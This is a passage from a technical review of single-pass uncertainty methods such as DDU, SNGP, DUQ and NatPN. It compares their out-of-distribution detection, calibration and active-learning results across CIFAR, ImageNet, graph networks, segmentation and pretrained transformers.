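Mukhoti and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.979 for DDU on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Postels and colleagues got 0.690 in 2021, with a standard deviation of 0.063 across five runs. Mukhoti and colleagues used a Wide ResNet with 96.0% accuracy, while Postels and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with 85.5%.

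A weaker network can explain part of the gap. Softmax entropy, which involves no density model, also did worse in the ResNet-18 than in the Wide ResNet, with its AUROC dropping by 0.113, from 0.944 to 0.831. DDU's AUROC dropped by 0.289, from above that of softmax entropy to well below it. Feature density must therefore have been more sensitive than softmax entropy to something that differed between the studies.

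Accuracy alone is unlikely to explain these results. When Postels and colleagues moved to the ResNet-50, DDU's accuracy rose from 85.5% to 88.4%, but its AUROC was still only 0.663. With the same change, SNGP's AUROC rose from 0.853 to 0.925 and MIR's from 0.850 to 0.916. Ray's ResNet-18 networks were about 93% accurate, but the Mahalanobis distance in an ordinary one had an AUROC of only 0.607 on SVHN.

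How the features are distributed could matter more than accuracy. One Gaussian per class fits badly if the classes have long tails or several clusters, and two networks with the same accuracy can differ in how well it fits. The number of features also matters. A ResNet-50 has 2,048, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class for estimating how they vary together. Mukhoti and colleagues also modified the shortcut connections in their networks, which may have preserved more of the input.

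We can't use the published numbers to choose between these explanations, because the studies differ in several ways at once. We also can't tell whether spectral normalization helped either version of DDU, since both used it. Training both architectures with and without spectral normalization, and fitting the same density model to each, would answer that question.

### Training, architecture and prior

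Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, varied the parts of such methods one at a time. They tested DUE and NatPN (natural posterior network), which fits a flexible density model to the features. NatPN converts the density at an input into a number of imaginary observations n, and combines the network's prediction with a uniform one:

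p = (n_prior · uniform + n · learned) / (n_prior + n)

This is the mixture from the decision-theoretic argument, with π(x) = n / (n_prior + n), so the prediction approaches a uniform distribution as the density falls.

Three versions of each network were trained to test the constraints: one without residual connections, one with residual connections only, and one with residual connections and spectral normalization, with a bound of c = 4 for DUE and c = 5 for NatPN. Each version was tested on detecting unfamiliar datasets and on generalization, meaning accuracy on altered versions of familiar images.

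In a two-dimensional test, the two classes differed only in their horizontal position, as in the running example where x₂ is irrelevant to the label. The network without residual connections collapsed the vertical direction, while the one with them generally did not. Adding spectral normalization with a loose bound to the residual network made little further difference.

Weight decay may explain this. In an ordinary layer, it shrinks the unused weights that carry x₂, which nearly erases x₂ from the features. A residual block computes x + g(x), so shrinking the unused weights in g leaves x₂ intact. If weight decay reduces an unused weight from 0.5 to 0.01, the ordinary layer's output for x₂ falls from 0.5·x₂ to 0.01·x₂, while the residual block's output falls only from 1.5·x₂ to 1.01·x₂.

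On real images, the full constraint improved detection in some simple tasks, such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. It did not significantly improve detection on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer. It also worsened generalization. Charpentier and colleagues give the example of a network trained on ordinary MNIST digits and tested on coloured ones. A network that keeps colour in its features can detect that the digits look different, but the colour may also change which digit it predicts.

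In the running example, suppose the network keeps x₂, and chance patterns in the training data give it a small weight, so that the logit for class B exceeds the logit for class A by 2x₁ − 0.3x₂. In the training data x₂ is between −1 and 1, so it changes this gap by at most 0.3. At (1, 8), however, the gap is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, and the network assigns the input to class A. A network that had discarded x₂ would have a gap of 2 and correctly choose class B, but it could not detect that the input was unusual.

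This trade-off can be avoided in principle. A classifier could give x₂ a weight of zero while a separate density model uses x₂ to detect novelty. The trade-off is harder to avoid when the same calculation produces both the prediction and the uncertainty, as in a Gaussian process, where a change in x₂ reduces the similarity to every training point.

Charpentier and colleagues also tested reconstruction. It did not prevent collapse in the two-dimensional test, where the features still fell on a single line. It slightly improved detection on MNIST but not on CIFAR-100. In their CIFAR example, the reconstructed images had lost detail, so adding a decoder does not necessarily make a network keep all the information in its input.

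Other choices had larger effects than the constraint. Charpentier and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 and averaged AUROC over five unfamiliar datasets:

- **Density model:** Replacing NatPN's simple density model with a more flexible one raised AUROC from 0.510 to 0.729, while accuracy rose by only half a percentage point.
- **Training scheme:** Training NatPN's density model together with the feature extractor gave 0.639, compared with 0.535 when the feature extractor stayed fixed. DUE's scores hardly differed.
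- **Pretraining:** With a ResNet-50, pretraining on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.891 for NatPN and from 0.817 to 0.902 for DUE.
- **Prior:** Five different kernels in DUE gave scores between 0.757 and 0.762.

Detection varied widely across the five datasets in these averages. One consists of SVHN images with every pixel value multiplied by 255, and most versions detected it perfectly. CelebA, a set of face photographs, was much harder. In the training-scheme experiment, NatPN's epistemic score usually rated the faces as more familiar than CIFAR-100 images, with AUROCs between 0.24 and 0.33.

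Larger feature vectors gave similar or better accuracy on both familiar and altered images, but vectors that were too large made NatPN's training numerically unstable and worsened detection. A feature extractor can therefore preserve information that the density model cannot use.

### Graph networks

Distance constraints are harder to define for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers in a citation network. Two papers can contain the same words but cite different work, so a distance based only on their words leaves out part of the input.

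Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024), in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, improved detection without retraining the network or constraining its features. Their method, GEBM, starts from a score called the energy:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Large logits z_k give an input a low energy, so it is treated as familiar. But the logits can grow without limit far from the training data, so a very strange input may look extremely familiar. GEBM corrects this with a penalty that rises as the logits move away from their usual values for each class. It then combines the node's own energy with the energies of its neighbourhood and wider cluster.

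On CoraML, a citation network, Fuchsgruber and colleagues replaced the word features of some papers with random noise. The plain energy had an AUROC of 0.257, well below chance, because the network gave the altered papers larger logits than the unaltered ones. GEBM had an AUROC of 0.864. When the unfamiliar papers came from topics left out of training, the AUROC rose only from 0.899 with the plain energy to 0.916 with GEBM.

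The noise test is an example of failure without feature collapse. GEBM uses only the outputs of the trained network, with and without smoothing over the graph, so those outputs still contained the information needed to identify the noise. The plain energy didn't capture that information, but a distance constraint would address feature collapse, which is a different problem. The main comparison includes no network with spectral normalization, so it doesn't measure whether a constraint would improve GEBM on graphs.

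### Using an earlier layer instead

If a network loses information only in its last layers, an uncertainty model can use features from an earlier layer. Jimenez and Katzfuss's version of this idea, probabilistic skip connections, needs no retraining. As described earlier, they choose the layer using nearest-mean accuracy and a cutoff of 0.2 on the variance ratio, which approximates NC1. If the chosen layer's ratio is very close to 0.2, they also use the layer on the other side of the cutoff.

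They then compress the chosen features with a Tucker decomposition, which resembles principal component analysis but reduces the number of channels and the number of image positions separately. Finally, they fit one Gaussian per class to detect unfamiliar inputs, and a linear classifier with a Laplace approximation to predict the class.

The two criteria are proxies for the two halves of the bi-Lipschitz condition. A ratio above 0.2 suggests sensitivity, because images within a class still have different features. High accuracy suggests smoothness, because images with similar content are close together in feature space.

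In the running example, the class means are at x₁ = −1 and 1, so the variance between the classes is 1. If a layer keeps both coordinates, x₂ adds a variance of 1/3 within each class, and the ratio of within-class variance to total variance is (1/3) / (4/3) = 0.25. If a later layer drops x₂, the ratio falls to almost zero, so the method would choose the earlier layer.

The cutoff can also reject a useful layer. If a layer halves x₂, the variance within each class falls to 1/12 and the ratio to 0.08. But the layer maps the novel input (1, 8) to (1, 4), still far outside the training range of −0.5 to 0.5 for the second coordinate.

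Jimenez and Katzfuss used these measures to compare ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without spectral normalization. The ratio stayed above 0.2 until the final layer in the network with spectral normalization, but fell below 0.2 some way before the end of the network without it. Spectral normalization therefore changes the features roughly as its proponents intend. Some middle layers of the unconstrained network also passed the cutoff, and their nearest-mean accuracy matched that of its last layer.

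They then tested detection on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes clear and ambiguous digits. Feature density had to separate the digits from FashionMNIST clothes, and the entropy of the predictions had to separate ambiguous digits from clear ones:

| Network | AUROC, clothes | AUROC, ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, spectral normalization | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18, skip connection | 0.99 | 0.93 |
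| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, skip connection | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The unmodified ResNet-18 already scored 0.99 at detecting clothes, so the results can't show that either remedy helps there. Both remedies lowered the score for ambiguous digits, and spectral normalization lowered it more.

VGG-16, which has no residual connections, is a more informative case. Moving the density model to an earlier layer raised its AUROC from 0.93 to 1.00 with no change to the network's weights. This supports the view that the later layers had discarded or shrunk differences that would have identified the clothes. However, the compression step also gives the density model fewer dimensions to fit, which could improve its AUROC even without feature collapse.

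Jimenez and Katzfuss compared calibration on familiar CIFAR-10 images, using a Wide ResNet over ten training runs. The ordinary network had an ECE of 0.023, and spectral normalization left it almost unchanged at 0.022. Adding a skip connection reduced it to 0.005, while accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. Only the network with the skip connection used a Laplace approximation in its new classifier, so part of the improvement in calibration may come from that.

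## Do the methods hold up on large datasets and realistic shifts?

Most of the evidence so far comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. When researchers say that a method "scales" beyond these datasets, they can mean that it trains at all on a large task, that it still detects novel inputs there, or that its uncertainty stays reliable as conditions change. A method can do one of these without doing the others. SNGP, for example, trains without trouble on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, but in a 2026 benchmark it was worse than an ordinary network at detecting unfamiliar images.

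### Training with many classes

DUQ has the most trouble with large tasks. It fails to train reliably even on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Liu and colleagues found that the gradient penalty restricted the network too much on this dataset, even when a Gaussian process replaced DUQ's output layer. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 18 methods on ImageNet but left out DUQ because of memory and stability problems. The benchmark published with *probly* in November 2026 has no ImageNet result for DUQ either.

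DUQ can also fail on a small task. One of the *probly* experiments trained small networks to recognise the 26 capital letters from 17 numerical measurements, adding labelled examples in each round. An ordinary network averaged 93% accuracy over the rounds when the new examples were chosen at random. DUQ averaged 20%, and SNGP averaged 24% or 29%, depending on the method used to choose examples. An unsuitable length scale could be the cause, since the benchmark fixed DUQ's at 0.1, but no experiment tested this.

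SNGP did much better on ImageNet in the 2022 experiments of Liu and colleagues:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.2% | 0.032 |
| SNGP | 76.1% | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.9% | 0.017 |

SNGP more than halved the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy, and was better calibrated than the ensemble. However, this comparison doesn't test whether SNGP can detect unfamiliar images.

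The better calibration may not come from distance awareness. Liu and colleagues tune SNGP's kernel amplitude on held-out images, and they note that this works much like temperature scaling, which divides all of an ordinary network's logits by one number, also tuned on held-out images. Mucsányi and colleagues found that temperature scaling greatly reduced ECE on ImageNet.

DDU can run on ImageNet, but its density model becomes very large. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so each class needs a covariance matrix with 4.2 million entries. ImageNet's 1,000 classes therefore need 4.2 billion entries, or about 17 gigabytes at four bytes each.

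A more serious problem is that ImageNet has about 1,281 training images per class, which is fewer than the number of features. The fitted variance for an average class is therefore zero in at least 768 directions. DDU probably had the same problem with 1% of Dirty-MNIST.

### DDU on ImageNet-O

Mukhoti and colleagues tested DDU on ImageNet with ImageNet-O as the unfamiliar data. With a ResNet-50, feature density had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.514 for softmax entropy and 0.624 for the better of two ensemble scores. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, feature density reached only 0.543.

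The lead over softmax is partly a result of how ImageNet-O was made. Its creators started with photographs of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They kept those that a ResNet-50 had assigned to one of the 1,000 classes with high confidence, then selected good examples by eye. The dataset therefore consists of images on which softmax confidence had already failed.

Testing a network only on unfamiliar images that it classifies with high confidence can greatly lower its AUROC. Suppose its confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 on familiar images, and between 0 and 1 on unfamiliar ones. Its AUROC is 0.75. If the test keeps only unfamiliar images with a confidence above 0.5, the AUROC falls to 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.75, it falls to 0.25.

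DDU's test used the same architecture as the filter, so a softmax AUROC close to chance is unsurprising. The filter probably hurts the ensemble's performance too, because networks with the same architecture tend to make similar mistakes. The selection didn't use feature density, so the filter should affect it less. The result shows that density can detect some images that softmax misses, but not how the two scores compare on unfamiliar images in general.

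### New classes in an independent benchmark

The *probly* benchmark gives a fairer comparison, because it uses four unfamiliar datasets that were not selected for high confidence. Two serve as near OOD:

- **SSB-hard** has 49,000 images from classes that closely resemble those of ImageNet.
- **NINCO** has 5,879 images, each checked by hand to make sure that it shows no object from an ImageNet class.

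The far-OOD datasets are iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals, and Textures, which contains close-ups of surfaces. The table shows the average AUROC over three runs for some of the 24 methods, including the ordinary network:

| Method | Near OOD | Rank | Far OOD | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 11 | 0.779 | 10 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 21 (tied) | 0.798 | 8 |
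| SNGP | 0.752 | 15 | 0.767 | 16 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 5 | 0.803 | 7 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 6 | 0.821 | 5 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.783 | 7 | 0.820 | 6 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 2 (tied) | 0.828 | 1 |

DDU beat the ordinary network by 0.019 on far OOD but was 0.096 worse on near OOD. SNGP was worse than the ordinary network on both. Temperature scaling beat DDU and SNGP on both, although it adds only one parameter to an ordinary network. On ImageNet-O, DDU beat softmax entropy by 0.199.

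DDU did much better on CIFAR-10 in the same benchmark. Its AUROC was 0.899 on near OOD and 0.935 on far OOD, compared with 0.901 and 0.928 for the ensemble. Out of 27 methods, DDU ranked fifth on near OOD and fourth on far OOD, while DUQ ranked 15th and 12th, and SNGP ranked 16th and 18th.

DDU's rank may have fallen on ImageNet because there were too few images per class to estimate a covariance matrix well. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet-18 with 512 features and about 4,500 training images per class, which is enough for this estimate, but the ImageNet experiments had more features than images per class. This explanation is untested, and the experiments also differed in architecture and training.

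The training setup could have put both DDU and SNGP at a disadvantage on ImageNet. The benchmark started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it for 20 more epochs, so spectral normalization had to change features that had formed without it. Training with the constraint from the start might give better results, but it would take more compute.

### How the choice of score changes the result

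The credal wrapper in the table uses the same ten networks as the ensemble, so it needs no extra training. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any of the ten networks assigns. It then considers every set of class probabilities within these limits and scores the input by the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among them. This raised AUROC from 0.783 to 0.800 on near-OOD data. But training ten networks on ImageNet took about 25 hours, compared with about three for one.

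SNGP's results depend even more on the choice of score. The benchmark scores each image by how much SNGP's sampled predictions disagree. With the same network and images, SNGP's AUROC on NINCO was 0.822 using the standard entropy-based measure of disagreement, 0.531 using a measure based on the Brier score, and 0.520 using one based on whether the predicted class is correct.

The last measure fails because it is zero whenever all the samples predict the same class. Suppose one sample gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. The entropy-based measure reflects the difference, but the class-based measure is zero because both samples predict "cat". SNGP's samples rarely predict different classes, so most images get the same score of zero.

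Disagreement may be the wrong quantity to use for SNGP. Mucsányi and colleagues tested a Gaussian process output layer without spectral normalization and found that the average entropy of its samples detected corrupted images notably better than their disagreement did. In theory, disagreement should do better, because average entropy is supposed to measure ambiguity. If SNGP behaves the same way, the *probly* ranking understates how well SNGP can detect unfamiliar images.

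They also found that the two quantities are hard to separate in practice. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between average entropy and disagreement was at least 0.78 for all 12 methods that produce several predictions or a distribution over them, including SNGP. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but they estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. Sampling the logits can in principle distinguish an ambiguous input from a novel one, but it did so poorly here.

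### Detecting corrupted photographs

Mucsányi and colleagues used familiar ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions as their unfamiliar data. The main test used severity level two of five, which lowers accuracy by 27%. DDU did worst of the 18 methods, with an AUROC of 0.675.

The comparison was not entirely even. For methods that produce several predictions, the benchmark reported the best of up to 14 scores, but for DDU it used only feature density. The researchers also tuned each method to predict its own mistakes, not to detect unfamiliar images. But they tuned the ordinary network the same way, and it still did better than DDU.

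The Mahalanobis detector did best when tested on corruptions of the same severity as those used to train its final stage. At level three, ensembles did better than the detector, and at levels four and five it did worse than the ordinary network. Good results from a detector trained on examples of unfamiliar data can therefore misleadingly suggest that it will do well on other data, even when the only difference is that the same corruptions are more severe.

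The corrupted photographs still show familiar classes, so a low AUROC on mild corruptions is a problem mainly when the corruptions cause mistakes.

Results on CIFAR-10 poorly predicted those on ImageNet. Across methods and scores, the rank correlation between the two datasets was 0.61 for ECE, 0.37 for detecting corrupted images, and 0.08 for agreement with human annotators about which images are ambiguous. Dataset size may not be the only reason, because the CIFAR-10 experiments used a Wide ResNet trained from scratch and the ImageNet experiments used a pretrained ResNet-50.

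### A driving simulation with a setting sun

In practice, conditions often change gradually. Postels and colleagues tested this kind of change with simulated driving scenes, in which a network had to classify every pixel. As the sun sank, the light differed more and more from the training conditions.

They measured how well each method's uncertainty ranked correct predictions above incorrect ones, using the relative area under the lift curve:

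1. Sort the predictions from most to least certain.
2. For each fraction q of the most certain predictions, compute their accuracy and divide it by the overall accuracy.
3. Average this ratio over all values of q and subtract 1.
4. Divide by the result for a perfect ranking, which puts every correct prediction before every incorrect one, and multiply by 100.

A perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one scores 0 on average. Suppose the first and third of four ranked predictions are correct, so the overall accuracy is 0.5. The accuracies of the top one, two, three and four predictions are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5. Averaging these, dividing by 0.5 and subtracting 1 gives 0.33. The same calculation for a perfect ranking gives 0.58, so the score is 100 × 0.33/0.58, or about 57.

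The results were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 25.9 |
| SNGP | 66.7 |
| MIR (reconstruction) | 72.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.2 |

SNGP and MIR, which need only one pass, did much better than softmax, closing 62% and 71% of the gap between softmax and dropout. MIR beat SNGP without constraining distances, so the improvement doesn't depend on such a constraint. But dropout was still much better than both, as it was when Postels and colleagues tested how well the methods detected mistakes on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

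Like AUROC, the score measures only ranking. A driving system that brakes when its confidence falls below a fixed threshold would also need the confidence values to stay accurate as the light fades.

### DDU on Pascal VOC

DDU did better on the same kind of task. Mukhoti and colleagues tested it with a DeepLab-v3+ segmentation network on Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs in which every pixel has a class label. They report that DDU's uncertainty was better than Monte Carlo dropout's and a deep ensemble's, and took much less time to compute.

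Dropout therefore beat SNGP and MIR in the driving simulation but lost to DDU on Pascal VOC. These results are compatible because the comparisons differ in test conditions as well as methods. Pascal VOC tests uncertainty on photographs similar to the training data, where the difficult pixels include object edges and easily confused classes, while the driving simulation tests it as the lighting changes. A method can do well on familiar kinds of photographs and still fail to become more uncertain as a scene gets darker.

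Segmentation may also suit DDU's density model because each labelled pixel can provide a feature vector. Even a 32-by-32 grid of features gives 1,024 vectors per photograph, though they aren't independent examples because neighbouring vectors are similar. A class is therefore much less likely to have fewer vectors than feature dimensions, a shortage that does occur on ImageNet.

### Predicting mistakes as corruption increases

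The uncertainty estimates of ordinary networks can still separate wrong predictions from correct ones well under some shifts. Mucsányi and colleagues increased the corruption of ImageNet photographs from level one to level five. Accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for this task stayed almost constant for every method except the Mahalanobis detector. Calibration, measured by ECE, also remained good at level one.

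On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell along with accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's much greater variety explains the difference. This could also help explain why softmax did so badly in the driving simulation, where the training images show a much narrower range of scenes. But the driving test used a different task and a different measure, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Choosing which predictions to keep

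Selective prediction uses uncertainty to decide which inputs a network should leave unanswered. The *probly* benchmark scores methods by rejecting the most uncertain images first and averaging the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. On ImageNet, the ensemble came first with 0.935, DDU sixth with 0.928, and SNGP 21st with 0.892. The ordinary network scored 0.927.

DDU's good rank is not evidence about feature density, because the benchmark used DDU's softmax entropy for this task. SNGP's low rank may be specific to this implementation. In the similar test by Mucsányi and colleagues, SNGP and every other method except the Mahalanobis detector scored above 0.91. Few methods beat the ordinary network there, so distance awareness can improve results on this task only slightly when the photographs are familiar.

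### Choosing which examples to label

The rankings changed again in active learning. On CIFAR-10, *probly* started with 1,000 labelled images and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. DUQ averaged 82.4% accuracy over the rounds, tied for the best among methods that use a single ordinary-sized network. DDU averaged 81.4% and SNGP 73.9%. An ordinary network averaged 79.4% with random images and 81.5% with margin sampling, which picks images whose two most likely classes have the closest probabilities. The ensemble averaged 84.3%, though mostly because it was more accurate to begin with.

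DDU's feature density was a worse guide than its own softmax entropy on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Feature density | Softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.4% | 81.9% |
| Capital letters | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| Synthetic data, five classes | 69.3% | 83.9% |

Mukhoti and colleagues found the opposite on MNIST, but their largest gain came from a pool made up mostly of ambiguous digits. When few examples are ambiguous, high entropy may instead identify examples near the decision boundary, whose labels help the network most. There is also little data for estimating density early on. The five-class experiment started with only 100 labelled examples, far fewer than the network's 1,024 features.

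The *probly* paper recommends deep ensembles for anyone who needs one method for all these tasks, and DDU when training several networks would take too much compute. Its results support DDU on CIFAR-10 and for far-OOD images on ImageNet. But an ordinary network with temperature scaling was simpler than DDU and more accurate at detecting new classes that resemble the ImageNet ones.

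## Do the methods work on large pretrained models?

Most of the networks described so far were trained on a single labelled dataset. Developers now usually start with a network already trained on a very large collection of images or text (pretraining), then train it further on a smaller task (fine-tuning). Pretraining has improved detection in image classifiers far more than a Gaussian process output layer has. Hardly anyone has tested the methods on language models with billions of parameters.

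### What pretraining changes

In the running example, the labels depend only on x₁, so the network can fit them without keeping x₂. Broad pretraining can make the network keep both if some pretraining tasks depend on x₁ and others on x₂. The novel input (1, 8) then stays apart from the training point (1, 0) in feature space.

Fine-tuning on the two original classes could then remove x₂ again, but it may be too brief. In the earlier example, weight decay left only about 2% of an unused weight after long training. With the same weight decay, 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 leave 99.5% of such a weight. The classification loss can act faster, because a new output layer starts with random weights. x₂ therefore affects the logits at first, and training can reduce this effect by changing h as well as g.

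Pretraining also makes "unfamiliar" ambiguous. Suppose a network sees many photographs of cars during pretraining and then learns to classify flowers. A picture of a car is new to the flower task but not to the network. Most benchmarks count it as out-of-distribution, and most scores measure distance from the flower images. Detecting the car is easier than detecting something absent from both datasets, because the network already learned during pretraining how cars differ from flowers. When the pretraining data cover much of the web, it is hard to find an input that is absent from both, or to prove that it is.

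### Pretrained vision transformers

The early evidence for pretraining comes from near-OOD detection. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a set of photographs in about 21,000 categories. They fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100 and tested whether the networks could detect CIFAR-10 images. The best earlier AUROC on this pair was about 0.85.

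| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (BiT R50x1) | 87.0% | 0.812 | 0.817 |
| Larger ResNet (BiT R101x3) | 91.6% | 0.837 | 0.901 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 0.902 | 0.953 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | 91.0% | 0.919 | 0.955 |

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets every patch influence every other one. A hybrid of a ResNet and a transformer scored slightly higher, at 0.962. The researchers scored about 0.96 when they sorted the images by eye.

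All four networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so pretraining data alone can't explain these results. The larger ResNet was slightly more accurate than the transformer but clearly worse at detection. Using labels in pretraining also mattered. A transformer pretrained without labels had an AUROC of 0.888, compared with 0.931 for one pretrained with labels and stopped early so that the two had similar accuracy. ImageNet-21k has categories for everyday objects such as cars and ships, so the network pretrained with labels had probably already learned to classify many of the "unfamiliar" objects.

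Fine-tuning seemed to help here. Fort and colleagues plotted the features of two CIFAR-100 classes, sunflowers and turtles, along with those of cars, which are not in CIFAR-100. The transformer already separated the three groups before fine-tuning, but the cars had clearly larger Mahalanobis distances only afterwards. This is only one plot of three classes, but it contrasts with Yang and colleagues' finding that training DINOv2 further on a single domain reduced the number of directions in its features and tended to worsen detection. The variety of the labelled data may explain the difference, since 100 classes of animals, plants and objects require more distinctions than a few types of tissue do.

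A few examples of the unfamiliar classes improved detection further. A simple classifier on the transformer's features reached an AUROC of 0.987 with one image from each CIFAR-10 class, and 0.995 with ten. The features therefore already contained nearly all the information needed, and the Mahalanobis distance missed some of it. Even the names of the unfamiliar classes were useful. CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, reached 0.948 by comparing each image with the names of both sets of classes. But these methods require knowing in advance what kinds of unfamiliar input to expect.

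Pretraining also helped outside images. On a benchmark of DNA sequences, a transformer pretrained without labels raised the best AUROC from 0.66 to 0.77.

### Adding a Gaussian process layer

In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested SNGP's output layer on large pretrained transformers for images and text. They left out spectral normalization because they considered the pretrained features already distance-aware, and they report that the output layer alone was sufficient. Their detection results include no version with spectral normalization, so the results don't show whether it would have helped.

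For images, the Gaussian process layer made almost no difference, while larger models did much better:

| Image model | Parameters | AUROC, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | AUROC, ImageNet vs Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 325 million | 0.929 | 0.828 |
| With Gaussian process layer | 325 million | 0.927 | 0.824 |
| Plex, small | 22 million | 0.864 | 0.773 |
| Plex, base | 87 million | 0.906 | 0.801 |
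| Plex, large | 325 million | 0.954 | 0.831 |

The full Plex image model does not use the Gaussian process layer. Its output layer models label noise, and it also uses BatchEnsemble, which needs fewer parameters than an ordinary ensemble because its members share most of their weights. Each member multiplies the shared weight in row i and column j by its own numbers r_i and s_j. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, an extra member therefore adds 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

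The comparison only partly tests the Gaussian process, because it used softmax confidence as the detection score for every model. The variance can affect detection only by changing this confidence, and the change was about 0.02 or less in the earlier numerical example. A score based directly on the variance might have done better.

Detection improved with the general quality of the network. Across the image models, detection AUROC had a correlation of 0.99 with performance on the pretraining data. Tran and colleagues suggest that prediction may matter more than uncertainty for recognising new classes.

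Pretraining did not help on retina scans, which look very different from web photographs. The best single ResNet-50 trained from scratch classified 90.9% of scans correctly, compared with 88.7% or 89.8% for the plain transformer, depending on its pretraining data. The Gaussian process layer didn't help either. One test used scans of more severe disease than the training set contained and excluded each model's least certain predictions. Accuracy averaged over exclusion rates was 94.4% for the plain transformer, 93.6% with the Gaussian process layer and 96.9% for the full Plex model.

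For text, Tran and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a pretrained language model, to name the general area, service and action for each request to a digital assistant. One set of unfamiliar requests was unrelated to the services in the training data. A harder set involved the same services but asked for actions that were not in the training data. The researchers measured the model's uncertainty as the average entropy of its predicted words.

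| Text model | AUROC, unrelated requests | AUROC, related requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain T5 | 0.987 | 0.877 |
| Gaussian process layer | 0.997 | 0.884 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.998 | 0.917 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.999 | 0.909 |
| BatchEnsemble and Gaussian process (Plex) | 0.997 | 0.890 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.991 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble and Gaussian process | 0.999 | 0.916 |

On unrelated requests, the plain model made few ranking errors, and the Gaussian process layer removed most of them. On related requests, the layer raised the deep ensemble's AUROC by 0.032 but lowered BatchEnsemble's by 0.019. Dropout did best on these requests, although it does not measure distance.

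### Which scores suit fine-tuned transformers

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned vision transformers to see whether the two need different scores. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and TinyImageNet. They used CLIP features to sort the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups. In each setting, they identified the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

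The transformers showed much weaker neural collapse. The mismatch between class means and output weights (NC3) ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 for the VGG-13 networks and from 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformers.

The best scores also differed between networks. For VGG-13, the largest logit and the energy score did best on near datasets, while the best scores on farther ones generally compared features with the class means or the decision boundaries. For the transformers, the best scores often measured the part of a feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. For example, suppose the training features vary widely in their first two coordinates, but the third always stays within 0.05 of zero. A new input with features (1, 2, 0.5) looks ordinary in the first two coordinates, but such a score would measure the third, which is at least ten times as large as any in the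 training data.

These residual scores can work only if the network still produces variation outside the main directions. Pretraining could plausibly produce this variation, because a pretrained network has learned distinctions that the new task doesn't need. But the transformers differed from the VGG-13 networks in architecture as well as pretraining, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

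The Mahalanobis distance rarely reached the top group for either kind of network. Normalizing the features improved it in 93% of the comparisons for VGG-13 and 61% for the transformers, but usually not enough to make it competitive. In a separate analysis of ImageNet models, the normalized version was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other score, while the ordinary version was best in 6%. Scores based on the class probabilities were best at detecting the network's mistakes on familiar images for both architectures.

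Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to choose scores for a new network from measurements of its neural collapse, without using any unfamiliar data. They fitted the selection rule to VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks. The gap between the best score on the rule's shortlist and the best score overall was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed score. On fine-tuned transformers, however, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well, so the rule doesn't yet help choose a detector for a pretrained transformer.

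None of the 22 scores came from DUQ, SNGP or DUE, so the study doesn't show whether those methods would improve a fine-tuned transformer.

### Language models with billions of parameters

A language model also has the form g(h(x)). It computes a feature vector from the text so far, and its output layer turns that vector into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). So the methods could apply in principle, but very few studies have tried them on models with billions of parameters.

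No published work appears to test spectral normalization on a language model with billions of parameters. The largest text model in the Plex study had 880 million. SNGP's gains on CLINC were measured on BERT, a much smaller model that classified short requests, so they are not evidence about models that generate text. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several single-pass methods as top-tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they treat uncertainty in large language models as a separate, emerging area.

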